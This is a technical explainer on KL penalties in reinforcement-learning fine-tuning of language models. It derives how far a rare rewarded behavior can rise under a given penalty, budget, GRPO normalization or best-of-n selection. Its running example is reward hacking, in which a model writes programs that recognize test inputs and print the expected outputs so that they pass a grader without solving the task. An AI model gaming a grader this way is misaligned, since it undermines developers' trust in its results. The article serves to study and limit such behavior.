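# KL penalties to a reference policy as a limit on amplifying rare behaviors

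## Policies, rewards and the KL penalty

A KL penalty is a term in the objective of reinforcement learning (RL) for language models. It subtracts from the model's reward an amount that grows with the distance between the model in training and a frozen earlier model, the reference policy. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty became common in the training of chat assistants, where it keeps text fluent and discourages odd outputs that happen to score well. It also matters for safety, because RL can turn a behavior that appears once in ten thousand samples into one that appears in most of them, if the behavior earns reward. The penalty discourages this by subtracting more from the reward as the behavior becomes more frequent than it was under the reference policy.

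### Language models as policies

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response, so the model defines a distribution over complete responses to any prompt. In RL, a *policy* assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) treats a language model as a policy, with the prompt as the situation and the response as the action.

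A *trajectory* is one complete sampled response, including any reasoning and tool calls. In classical RL, a trajectory alternates between many actions and the changes they cause in an environment. Lambert (2026) says in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the structure is usually simpler for language models, with one prompt, one response and one reward for the whole response. A *behavior* is the set of trajectories that share a strategy, such as solving the task or exploiting the grader, and its probability is the sum of their probabilities.

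Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce fixed example responses token by token. In RL, the model instead samples its own responses, a grader scores them, and a weight update makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. How strongly the update raises or lowers a response's probability depends on its *advantage*, which is how much better it scored than the policy's typical response to the same prompt.

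Graders come in two main kinds. RL from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons to predict which responses people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program marks each response right or wrong, for instance by comparing a final number with the known answer or by running tests on generated code. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek chose rule-based rewards for its reasoning model on math, code and logic tasks because neural reward models had proved susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale RL. *Reward hacking* means earning reward by exploiting the grader instead of doing the intended task. It can also happen with rule-based rewards, for example when a test suite has gaps.

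DeepSeek trained the model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from its earlier paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and scores each relative to the others. This score, called the advantage, is the response's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO therefore doesn't need the extra network that older algorithms train to predict the expected reward.

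### A behavior that appears once in 10,000 samples

Suppose a model writes programs and a grader runs each one on a set of tests. Before RL, one response in 10,000 exploits the grader with a program that recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected outputs without solving the problem. The exploit's *base rate*, its probability under the reference policy, is 0.0001. The grader gives a reward of 1 to both the exploit and a correct program, and 0 to a failing program.

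How strongly RL reinforces such a response depends on the other responses in its group. For example, a GRPO group of 16 might contain one exploit. If the other 15 programs are correct, all the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. If the other 15 fail, the exploit has an advantage of about +3.9 and each failure about −0.26, so the update strongly reinforces the exploit. The exploit therefore becomes more likely through training on problems that the model cannot yet solve. Each increase also makes the exploit more frequent in later batches, which gives training more instances to reinforce.

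A tester may have no warning of this. If the model produces an exploit in 1 of every 10,000 responses before training, someone who reads 1,000 responses has about a 90% chance of seeing none. Training draws far more samples. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the version of its model that skipped SFT, for 10,400 steps of 512 responses each, about 5.3 million in total. A behavior with the same base rate would appear about 530 times in a run of that size, even if training never raised its probability.

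The mismatch matters most for strategic behaviors such as deceiving a grader. To deceive a grader, a response has to reflect some guess about what checks the output and what that check misses, and then pass without revealing how. A model fresh from pretraining or SFT may seldom put all of this together. When it does, the result may look to a tester like an ordinary correct answer. Developers cannot write a test or a reward deduction that targets a behavior nobody has noticed. A KL penalty applies even to unnoticed behaviors, because it depends only on how probable the response was under the reference policy and how probable it is now.

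### KL divergence and the penalized objective

The KL divergence of a policy from its reference is an average over responses sampled from the policy. For each response, take the logarithm of its probability under the policy and subtract the logarithm of its probability under the reference:

KL(policy || reference) = average of [log policy(response) − log reference(response)]

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero.

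Sorting all responses into two outcomes, exploit and everything else, makes the quantity easy to compute by hand. Let p be the exploit's base rate and q its probability after some training:

KL = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

For p = 0.0001 and q = 0.5, the first term is 0.5 × ln(5,000), or 4.26. The second is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9999), or −0.35. The sum is 3.91 nats. The divergence over complete responses is at least this large, because sorting responses into two bins cannot increase the divergence.

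| Exploit's share of responses after training | KL from the reference (nats) | Charge at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| 1% | 0.036 | 0.004 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 3.91 | 0.39 |
| 90% | 7.96 | 0.80 |
| 100% | 9.21 | 0.92 |

Removing the exploit altogether adds almost nothing to the KL divergence from the reference policy, while making it common adds a lot. But this larger increase grows only with the logarithm of the exploit's rarity. If the exploit were ten times rarer under the reference policy, the KL divergence of a policy that always used it would be only 2.3 nats higher.

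KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. The usual penalty is the *reverse* KL, which averages over the trained policy's own samples. Lambert describes its characteristic effect as a large penalty when the new model puts substantial probability where the reference put little, which is what happens when a rare behavior becomes common. The *forward* KL, KL(reference || policy), averages over the reference's samples, in which the exploit hardly ever appears. For the same increase from 0.0001 to 0.5, the forward KL is 0.69 nats, nearly all of it because the total probability of all other behavior halves.

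The penalized objective combines reward and distance:

maximize: average reward − β × KL(policy || reference)

The penalty strength β sets how much reward the policy loses per unit of KL divergence, and the last column of the table shows the penalty when β is 0.1. On a problem that the model cannot otherwise solve, a policy that always exploits the grader gets a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.92. The exploit therefore still has a small net gain of 0.08, even at that extreme.

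Without the penalty, nothing in the objective preserves the original distribution. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the best-scoring response, or on several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse and stress that it would occur even with a perfect reward function. In the running example, correct programs and exploits tie, so pure reward maximization scores a policy that always solves the problem the same as one that always cheats. The penalized objective distinguishes between them, and it has an exact optimum in which each response's probability still depends on its probability under the reference policy.

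### Why clipping does not do the same job

Many RL algorithms for language models also limit the size of each update, and descriptions of training sometimes present this as a constraint on how far the model can move. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017) introduced the limit as part of proximal policy optimization (PPO), and GRPO inherits it. PPO takes the ratio between a token's probability under the current policy and its probability under the version of the policy that sampled the batch. This ratio is 1 at the start of each batch. If a token has a positive advantage, its gradient becomes zero once the ratio rises above 1 + ε, where ε is often around 0.2. If the advantage is negative, the gradient becomes zero once the ratio falls below 1 − ε.

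Clipping compares the policy with the model that generated the current batch. The updated model generates the next batch, so the ratio starts again at 1. A behavior that becomes 20% more probable with each batch rises from 1 in 10,000 to one half in 47 batches without leaving the clipping range. By then, a KL penalty against the original model would apply to a divergence of at least 3.91 nats, whereas clipping does not measure the total change.

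Even within one batch, clipping limits change only loosely. It removes the incentive to push the probability ratio past a threshold, but according to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), it bounds neither the ratio nor the KL divergence. Language-model versions of PPO usually clip each token separately, and small changes multiply along a response. If each of 100 tokens becomes 5% more probable, the whole response becomes about 130 times as probable. The clipping parameter ε also varies widely. In the first RL stage of *DeepSeek-R1*, it was 10, which leaves the incentive in place until the ratio reaches 11. According to Lambert, developers often run PPO and GRPO with a single gradient step per batch, in which case clipping never acts because the policy is still the version that sampled the batch.

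Unlike clipping, a KL penalty can limit distance from a fixed reference policy, but that reference can also change during training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a training procedure in several rounds, with a KL term that measured distance from the previous round's policy instead of the first one. This effectively weakened the regularization.

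### Where the penalty came from

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to recurrent networks that generated melodies and candidate drug molecules. They kept a fixed copy of a network that had learned from data, then used RL to train a second network to earn reward while staying close to the copy. For the melodies, the reward came from rules of music theory, which only partly captured what makes a tune good. Earlier methods had let RL overwrite what the network had learned from data, whereas the penalty preserved that knowledge and, with it, the variety of the outputs.

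Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, a 774-million-parameter language model, and rewarded it according to human judgments. They used the KL penalty to encourage varied output and to keep the policy within the range where the reward model's scores are valid. In their story-continuation tasks, the penalty was also part of the task definition, because labelers judged only the style of a continuation and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

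Their results include a behavior that became much more common under a KL penalty. The share of the model's summaries of Reddit posts that opened with the post's first three words rose from 1.3% before RL to 28.3% after. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but didn't cover copying. Copied text is usually accurate, so copying earned reward. The copying was mostly harmless and, with a base rate above 1%, not rare, but the mechanism is the same as in the running example.

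A coding error in the same project showed that a model can remain fluent while learning behavior it was meant to avoid. The bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty in a way that still pulled the model toward natural language. Because labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model learned to write it fluently whatever the prompt.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues measured the policy's distance from a model that had undergone SFT on summaries, which is still a common choice of reference. They also varied β to test the effect of optimizing the policy harder against the reward model. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, labelers' preference for them fell while the reward model predicted continued improvement, and its scores eventually became negatively correlated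 with human preference. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues used the same arrangement for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. They applied the penalty at every token, with the stated aim of mitigating over-optimization of the reward model. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) discusses the penalty under training stability, on the grounds that errors in the reward model also make the gradient updates inaccurate.

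These reasons concern text quality and the weaknesses of learned reward models. The same formula also limits the amplification of rare behaviors, but the penalty was not introduced for that purpose. This matters because much of reasoning training now uses RLVR, which replaces the reward model with a program. A program that runs tests has no training distribution for the policy to stray from, and Lambert notes that many developers have switched the penalty off.

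## Calculating how far a penalty lets a rare behavior rise

For a given prompt, reference policy, reward and penalty strength β, exactly one distribution over responses maximizes the penalized objective. Its formula is simple enough for a reader to calculate by hand the probability of a rewarded behavior under this distribution. This probability is the behavior's *ceiling*, and it depends on the base rate p, on β, and on the *reward gap* Δ, which is the behavior's reward minus the reward of its alternatives.

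### The optimum of the penalized objective

Write r(y) for the reward of a response y sampled from the policy. The penalized objective is then

average of [r(y) − β ln(policy(y) / reference(y))]

Now define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by an exponential of the reward:

optimum(y) = reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(optimum(y) / reference(y)) + β ln Z. When this expression replaces the reward in the objective, the reference cancels:

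penalized objective = β ln Z − β × KL(policy || optimum)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is zero if the policy equals the optimum and negative otherwise, because a KL divergence is never negative. So no other policy can do as well. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the proof in this form.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with calculus, which makes it easier to see where the exponential comes from. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot change the objective, so r(y) − β ln(policy(y) / reference(y)) must be the same for every response. If one response earns one unit more reward than another, its log-ratio must be higher by 1/β, so its ratio of policy to reference probability must be exp(1/β)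 times as large.

Physicists call this a Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution, with β as the temperature. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), Ziebart derived the same form for RL in 2010, with a uniform distribution in place of the reference model.

The formula also covers agents that act over many steps, if the environment's dynamics are deterministic. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to whole trajectories in this setting. A coding agent's environment is deterministic if the same tool calls always return the same output. If a tool's output is random, the formula is no longer exact, because the policy can shift only its own choices and not the tool's output.

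### The optimum as a Bayesian posterior

Korbak and colleagues interpret the optimum as the result of Bayesian inference. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the likelihood of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales. Here the reference policy is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the likelihood, and the optimum is the posterior. The evidence is that the response is good as measured by the reward. A likelihood cannot exceed 1, so their derivation assumes that rewards are never positive. Subtracting a large enough constant from every reward meets this assumption without changing the optimum, because the constant cancels when dividing by Z.

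The exploit in the running example has a base rate of 1 in 10,000 on a problem the model cannot otherwise solve. After subtracting 1 from the rewards, a program that passes gets 0 and one that fails gets −1. At β = 0.1 the likelihoods are 1 for passing and exp(−10), about 1 in 22,000, for failing. Someone could therefore sample from the optimum without any training by sampling from the reference policy, keeping every program that passes, and keeping each failing program with a probability of 1 in 22,000. Out of a million samples they would keep 100 exploits and about 45 failing programs, so exploits would make up 69% of the result.

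Korbak and colleagues use the Bayesian interpretation to explain why models trained with the penalty stay fluent and varied. The same interpretation shows why a low base rate gives limited protection, since the base rate is a prior and strong enough evidence can overcome any prior above zero. Lowering β strengthens the evidence. As β approaches zero, failing programs disappear and the policy approaches the *filtered model*, which is the reference policy conditioned on the grader accepting the response. If only exploits pass, the filtered model always exploits. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves that the policy approaches the filtered model for pass/fail rewards, and that this model has the smallest KL divergence from the reference of all distributions that always pass.

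### The odds rule

To get the probability of a behavior at the optimum, add up the formula over all the responses that belong to it. If they all earn the same reward, their total is p × exp(reward of the behavior/β) / Z. If the alternatives also share a single reward, their total is (1 − p) × exp(reward of the alternatives/β) / Z. Dividing one by the other removes Z and gives the main rule, where q is the ceiling:

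q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × exp(Δ/β)

The odds of the behavior rise by a factor of exp(Δ/β). Solving for q gives

q = p exp(Δ/β) / (1 − p + p exp(Δ/β))

The table shows the ceilings for a reward gap of 1, as when a grader gives 1 to the exploit and 0 to everything else.

| β | Factor applied to the odds | Ceiling for p = 10⁻² | Ceiling for p = 10⁻⁴ | Ceiling for p = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 0.074% | 0.00074% |
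| 0.1 | 22,000 | 99.6% | 69% | 2.2% |
| 0.02 | 5 × 10²¹ | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.001 | 2 × 10⁴³⁴ | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

These ceilings apply to prompts on which nothing else earns the reward; correct solutions compete with the exploit and lower its ceiling.

With a reward gap of 1, the penalty goes from strict to useless within a narrow range of β. At β = 0.5, a behavior with a base rate of 1% stays below 7% at the optimum. At β = 0.02, a behavior with a base rate of 10⁻²¹ would become common. No training run draws enough samples to produce anything that rare, so a β of 0.02 sets no limit at the optimum on behaviors that training can find.

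The reward gap matters as much as β, because only their ratio enters the rule. If failing programs earn 0.5 for passing half of the tests while the exploit still earns 1, the gap is 0.5, and at β = 0.1 the ceiling for p = 10⁻⁴ falls from 69% to 1.5%. If a developer instead codes passing as +1 and failing as −1, the gap is 2 and the ceiling rises above 99.99%. A developer therefore can't interpret a β from another project without comparing the two projects' reward scales.

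If rewards vary within a group of responses, the rule still holds with the single reward replaced by a kind of average, β ln(average of exp(r(y)/β)), where the inner average is over the reference policy's samples from that group. At small β this value is close to the highest reward in the group, so a few very high-scoring versions of an exploit can determine how far the whole behavior rises.

### Choosing β for a given ceiling

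Solving the odds rule for β gives the penalty strength that holds a behavior to a chosen share q:

β = Δ / [ln(q/(1 − q)) + ln((1 − p)/p)]

For a share of one half, the first logarithm is zero, so β = Δ / ln((1 − p)/p). With a reward gap of 1, β is 0.22 for a base rate of 10⁻², 0.11 for 10⁻⁴ and 0.072 for 10⁻⁶. A rough estimate of the base rate is enough to find the right region for β, because β depends on the logarithm of the base rate. An error of a factor of 100, from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶, changes β by only a third.

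The ceiling is much more sensitive to β. For p = 10⁻⁴, it is 1% at β = 0.217, 10% at 0.143, 50% at 0.109 and 90% at 0.088. Weakening the penalty by a factor of about 2.5 raises the exploit's ceiling from 1% to 90%, so it makes sense to leave a wide margin when choosing β.

Dymetman uses the same equation for the opposite purpose, to find the β that raises a model's success rate to a target. For a target of 90%, β must be about 0.23 if the reference succeeds 10% of the time and 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. He argues that a target success rate is easier to interpret than β, whose effect depends on the reference's success rate.

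A penalty weak enough to let RL bring out a rare skill can also let a rare exploit rise, because the penalty depends on how likely a behavior is under the reference, not on whether the developer wants it. At β = 0.23, the value that raises a 10% success rate to 90%, an exploit with a base rate of 10⁻⁴ reaches only 0.8% on prompts where it alone earns reward. But if the reference shows the desired skill only once in a thousand attempts, raising it to 90% takes a β of about 0.11, at which the same exploit reaches 47% on those prompts.

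Some training objectives weaken the penalty particularly on hard prompts. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) studies training on pass@k, the probability that at least one of k responses succeeds. Developers use pass@k to keep a model's solutions varied and to direct training toward problems the model seldom solves. The optimum has the same exponential form, but with β replaced by an effective β of β / (k(1 − q)^(k−1)), where q is the success rate at the optimum. The effective β is close to β/k when success is rare and grows large once success is common.

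Switching from ordinary training to pass@k with β unchanged can make a moderately rare exploit less common and a very rare one much more common. With k = 8 and β = 0.1, solving the equation for an exploit with base rate p = 10⁻⁴ gives a ceiling of 28%, compared with 69% under ordinary training. For p = 10⁻⁶, the ceiling is 23%, about ten times the 2.2% under ordinary training.

### Using a KL budget

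A developer can also set a *KL budget*, a fixed cap on the total KL divergence, and train the model to maximize reward within it. Mroueh notes in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) that the best policy under a cap has the same exponential form as before, with β set to whatever value makes the divergence equal the cap. In practice, according to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), developers often adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target. The ceilings then change during the run, rising whenever β falls.

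How much a behavior can rise within a budget follows from splitting the KL divergence into parts. Sort the responses into the behavior, whose share rises from p to q, and everything else. Then

total KL = [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))] + q × (KL within the behavior) + (1 − q) × (KL within the rest)

The expression in square brackets is the two-outcome divergence from the running example, and it is the smallest divergence that can raise the behavior's probability from p to q. The last two terms measure how much the relative probabilities change within each group. The optimum of the penalized objective reaches this minimum when rewards are equal within each group, because it then multiplies the probability of every response in a group by the same factor. As q approaches 1, the minimum approaches ln(1/p), which is 4.6 nats for p = 10⁻² and 13.8 for p = 10⁻⁶, compared with 9.2 for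 the exploit in the running example.

Solving for q gives the highest share that each budget allows:

| KL budget (nats) | p = 10⁻² | p = 10⁻⁴ | p = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 36% | 16% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 58% | 28% | 18% |
| 5 | 100% | 62% | 41% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 76% |

Unlike the ceilings under a penalty, these limits do not depend on the reward. A budget of 1 nat holds an exploit with a base rate of 10⁻⁴ to 16% even if its reward is a thousand times that of anything else. But extreme rarity gives less protection under a budget than under a penalty. Reducing the base rate from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ lowers the limit from 16% to 9.5% under a budget of 1 nat, whereas it lowers the ceiling from 69% to 2.2% under a penalty with β = 0.1.

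The table also assumes that the policy uses its whole budget on this one behavior. Anything else it learns on the same prompt, such as a new style or longer reasoning, leaves less for the exploit. But a budget averaged over many prompts, as in Mroueh's formulation, is a much looser limit, because training can use more of it on some prompts than on others. If an exploit works on 1% of prompts, making it certain on those prompts takes 9.2 nats on each of them but adds only 0.092 nats to the average, which an average budget of 0.1 nats would permit.

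Mroueh derives a more general limit from the distance between two distributions. For rewards between 0 and 1, the average reward can rise by at most the square root of half the KL divergence. This limit is far too loose for rare behaviors. At 2 nats it allows a rise of 1, the full range of the reward, while the calculation for two groups shows that an exploit with a base rate of 10⁻⁴ can reach at most 28%.

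### Best-of-n sampling as a scale for nats

Nats are hard to picture, so researchers often compare them with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest reward. Many papers, including the summarization study by Stiennon and colleagues, gave its KL divergence from the reference as ln n − (n − 1)/n. By this formula, 1 nat corresponds to choosing the best of about 6 samples, 2 nats to the best of 19, 5 nats to the best of 400 and 10 nats to the best of 60,000.

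Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that the expression is an upper bound on the divergence and that the true value can be far lower. In their example, the model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Even if the selected output is good every time, its divergence from the reference is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the expression grows without limit as n increases.

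The bound is accurate when no two responses have the same reward and each response is so improbable that the n samples are unlikely to include it twice. Long responses scored by a reward model nearly meet these conditions, but responses scored by a pass/fail grader do not, because huge numbers of them get the same score. Mroueh proved that the expression is still an upper bound when rewards tie.

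When rewards are pass/fail and ties are broken at random, the two-group formula gives the exact KL divergence. If only the exploit passes and its base rate is 10⁻⁴, the best of 1,000 samples is an exploit whenever at least one of the samples is, which has a probability of 9.5%. The divergence is then 0.56 nats, while the bound is 5.9 nats. For the best of 10,000 samples, the probability is 63%, the divergence is 5.2 nats and the bound is 8.2 nats.

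Judging the size of a measured divergence by best-of-n can understate how often a policy produces a rare exploit. On the usual scale, 0.56 nats corresponds to the best of about 4 samples, which would produce an exploit with a reference probability of 1 in 10,000 about once in 2,500 tries. But a policy at that distance can produce it almost 10% of the time. With pass/fail rewards, best-of-n also gives exactly the same distribution as the optimal policy under a KL penalty of some strength. For this exploit, the best of 10,000 matches the optimum at β = 0.103, so a penalty of about 0.1 permits as much selection as drawing 10,000 responses and keeping one that passes, if any do.

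### Why GRPO permits a larger rise

The ceilings above weigh the penalty against the reward as the grader assigns it. GRPO uses the advantage instead. For a pass/fail grader and a success rate s, the standard deviation in the advantage is √(s(1 − s)), which is small when success is rare. Dividing by it widens the gap between passing and failing from 1 to 1/√(s(1 − s)), while β stays the same. Multiplying β by the standard deviation would have the same effect, and Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, attribute this form of the result to Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*

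Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out what happens when this normalization repeats throughout training. In his idealized version, each round normalizes the rewards with the success rate of the previous round's policy and then moves all the way to the optimum of the resulting objective. The reference policy stays fixed, with success rate p. Each round's success rate then follows from the previous one:

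s_new/(1 − s_new) = p/(1 − p) × exp(1 / (β√(s_old(1 − s_old) + ε)))

This is the odds rule with Δ replaced by 1/√(s_old(1 − s_old) + ε), where the small constant ε prevents division by zero. If only the exploit passes, p is the exploit's base rate.

For p = 10⁻⁴ and ε = 10⁻⁵, the value in Mroueh's plots, the gap in the first round is 95. At β = 0.1, this takes the exploit to nearly 100% in that round. The gap is smallest, at 2, when half the responses succeed, so at β = 0.1 the odds rise by a factor of at least exp(20) in every round. That is enough to take a behavior with a base rate of 10⁻⁶ to 99.8%, compared with a ceiling of 2.2% without the normalization.

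Mroueh proves that any success rate at which the recurrence can settle is higher than p. There may be several such rates, or the recurrence may never settle, as he reports for β = 5 and p = 0.001. According to the formula, the success rate then rises from 0.1% to 35% in the first round, falls to 0.15% in the second and rises to 14% in the third. With unnormalized rewards, the same penalty would let it rise only to 0.12%. The swings occur because each round fully optimizes an objective that uses an outdated success rate. Ghosh and colleagues model GRPO training as a damped oscillator and likewise find that training becomes unstable if the policy that generates the samples is updated too rarely.

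Real training takes smaller steps, and the success rate then climbs until the penalty balances the effect of the reward. This happens at the first rate above p that satisfies the recurrence with s_new equal to s_old. Ignoring ε, the β needed to stop the success rate at q is the β for unnormalized rewards divided by √(q(1 − q)).

The effective gap also depends on group size, because GRPO estimates the standard deviation from a few responses, while Mroueh's formula uses the exact value. In a group of G responses, a single success has an advantage of √(G − 1) no matter how rare it is, and groups without a success add nothing. Averaged over all groups, the effective gap for a very rare behavior is therefore about √(G − 1). For groups of 16 this is 3.9, which is much less than 95 but still almost four times the original gap.

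| Share at which an exploit with p = 10⁻⁴ stops rising | β, unnormalized rewards | β, GRPO with exact standard deviation | β, GRPO with groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.22 | 2.2 | 0.81 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

At values of β slightly below those in the last row, the exploit keeps rising under GRPO until it is nearly certain. This happens because the standard deviation shrinks again as success becomes common, which widens the gap. At β = 0.2, an exploit that would reach only 1.5% with unnormalized rewards rises to almost 100% under GRPO.

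### What the formulas assume

The ceilings describe the optimum, and a training run may stop well before reaching it. Mroueh tested his recurrence by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. He used GRPO with groups of 16 and β = 0.1. After one pass through the training problems, the average success rate on 1,319 test questions had risen from 21% to 37.5%. At that β, the recurrence predicts near-certain success on any question that the reference policy solves even occasionally. Success rates moved closer to the predicted values during training but then stopped short of them, which Mroueh attributes to computational and statistical errors. An exploit's rate could likewise stay far below its ceiling because the run was short, and longer training might bring it closer.

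The formulas also assume that the model can represent any distribution over responses. If it cannot, a behavior may rise above its ceiling. Dymetman demonstrates this with three-token sequences from a vocabulary of three tokens, which the grader accepts if the first and last tokens match. His policy chooses the last token based only on the middle one, so it cannot learn the rule directly, but it can still pass by repeating one token throughout. The three such sequences make up about 51% of the filtered model's output. They made up 97% of the trained policy's output at β = 0.2, and a single one of them made up 97% at β = 0.1.

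A language model is far more flexible than this toy policy, but Dymetman cites proofs that for some simple graders, no model that generates text token by token can match the filtered model. A real network also uses the same weights for every prompt, while the formulas let the policy change independently on each prompt. An exploit that training reinforces on one kind of problem may therefore spread to other kinds where its base rate was much lower.

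The formulas also apply only to the reverse KL. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* points out that the target distribution depends on the type of regularizer as well as its strength, so a forward KL penalty would need its own calculation.

The cost formula for two groups needs none of these assumptions, since it holds for any pair of distributions. It also gives a limit for unfinished training. If a policy does at least as well as the reference on the penalized objective for a prompt, its penalty cannot be larger than its gain in reward:

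β × [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))] ≤ (q − p) × Δ

For p = 10⁻⁶, β = 0.1 and Δ = 1, this bound limits the exploit's probability to about 6%, compared with 2.2% at the exact optimum. For p = 10⁻⁴, it does not limit the probability at all, because exploiting the grader every time still gives a small gain after subtracting the KL penalty.

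## When several behaviors earn the same reward

The ceilings in the previous section apply to prompts on which only the exploit passes the grader. On most prompts, correct solutions pass too, and a pass/fail grader gives them the same reward. Training to the penalized optimum therefore makes failing responses less likely but leaves the ratio of exploits to correct solutions exactly as it was under the reference policy.

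### An easy task and a hard task

At the optimum, two responses with the same reward get the same factor exp(reward/β), so the factor cancels from their ratio. Adding up the responses in each behavior gives

optimum(exploit) / optimum(correct) = reference(exploit) / reference(correct)

When two behaviors earn the same reward, β drops out of the odds rule, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference policy at any penalty strength. According to *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, the same is true of a forward KL penalty.

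Suppose the reference policy uses an exploit in 0.1% of its attempts at each of two programming tasks. It solves the easy task correctly 50% of the time and the hard one 0.001% of the time. The grader gives a reward of 1 to any attempt that passes and 0 to any that fails.

| Task and policy | Correct | Exploit | Failing | Exploit's share of accepted responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, reference | 50% | 0.1% | 49.9% | 0.2% |
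| Easy, optimum at β = 0.5 | 87.9% | 0.18% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| Easy, optimum at β = 0.1 | 99.8% | 0.20% | 0.005% | 0.2% |
| Hard, reference | 0.001% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% |
| Hard, optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.007% | 0.73% | 99.3% | 99% |
| Hard, optimum at β = 0.1 | 0.95% | 94.8% | 4.3% | 99% |

The exploit's base rate and the KL penalty are the same on both tasks. On the easy task, the exploit's probability can at most double, because nearly all of the probability that failing programs lose goes to correct solutions. On the hard task, it goes to the exploit instead. The outcome depends on how common the exploit is relative to correct solutions. An exploit with a base rate of one in a million would still become the model's usual output on a task that the model solves correctly once in 100 million attempts.

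A stronger penalty does not help on the hard task. At β = 0.5 the exploit stays below 1%, but correct programs stay below 0.01%, so the model has not learned the task. The penalty preserves the ratio between the two behaviors, so it can keep the exploit rare only by keeping the correct solution rare too. Changing the reference policy alters the ratio. If further supervised training raised correct solutions on the hard task from 0.001% to 1% and left the exploit at 0.1%, the exploit's share of accepted responses would fall from 99% to 9%.

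The filter result also affects how to measure whether training has amplified an exploit. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) point out in *Wrong the Same Way* that the share of exploits among accepted responses, pooled over prompts, can rise even if the ratio on every prompt stays fixed. In a training set split evenly between the easy and hard tasks, exploits make up 0.4% of the reference policy's accepted responses, nearly all of which come from the easy task. As β approaches zero, the grader accepts every response on both tasks, and the pooled share rises to 50%. A developer who instead averages the per-prompt shares would get 50% both before and after training.

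### The filtered model

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues proved in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) that the optimum approaches the filtered model as β falls to zero. Dymetman, a co-author, later showed that, at any β, the total variation distance between the two equals the share of the optimum's responses that fail. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any set of responses. At β = 0.1 it is 4.3% on the hard task and 0.005% on the easy one, so lowering β further would change little on either task.

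The filtered model's KL divergence from the reference is ln(1/acceptance rate), where the acceptance rate is the probability that the grader accepts a response from the reference policy. This comes to 0.69 nats on the easy task and 6.9 nats on the hard one. A large divergence on a prompt thus indicates that the reference policy rarely passed, but not whether the filtered model has learned to solve the problem or to exploit the grader.

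Dymetman's conversion of β into a target success rate has the same limitation, because it controls how often the grader accepts a response, which equals the model's success rate only if the grader makes no mistakes. The conversion requires the reference policy's acceptance rate, which he suggests estimating by running the grader on a batch of its responses. A target of 90% requires β = 0.46 on the easy task and β = 0.11 on the hard task. (If the reference policy already passes 90% of the time, β is infinite, because the policy doesn't have to change.) At these settings, exploits make up 0.18% of all responses on the easy task and 89% on the hard task.

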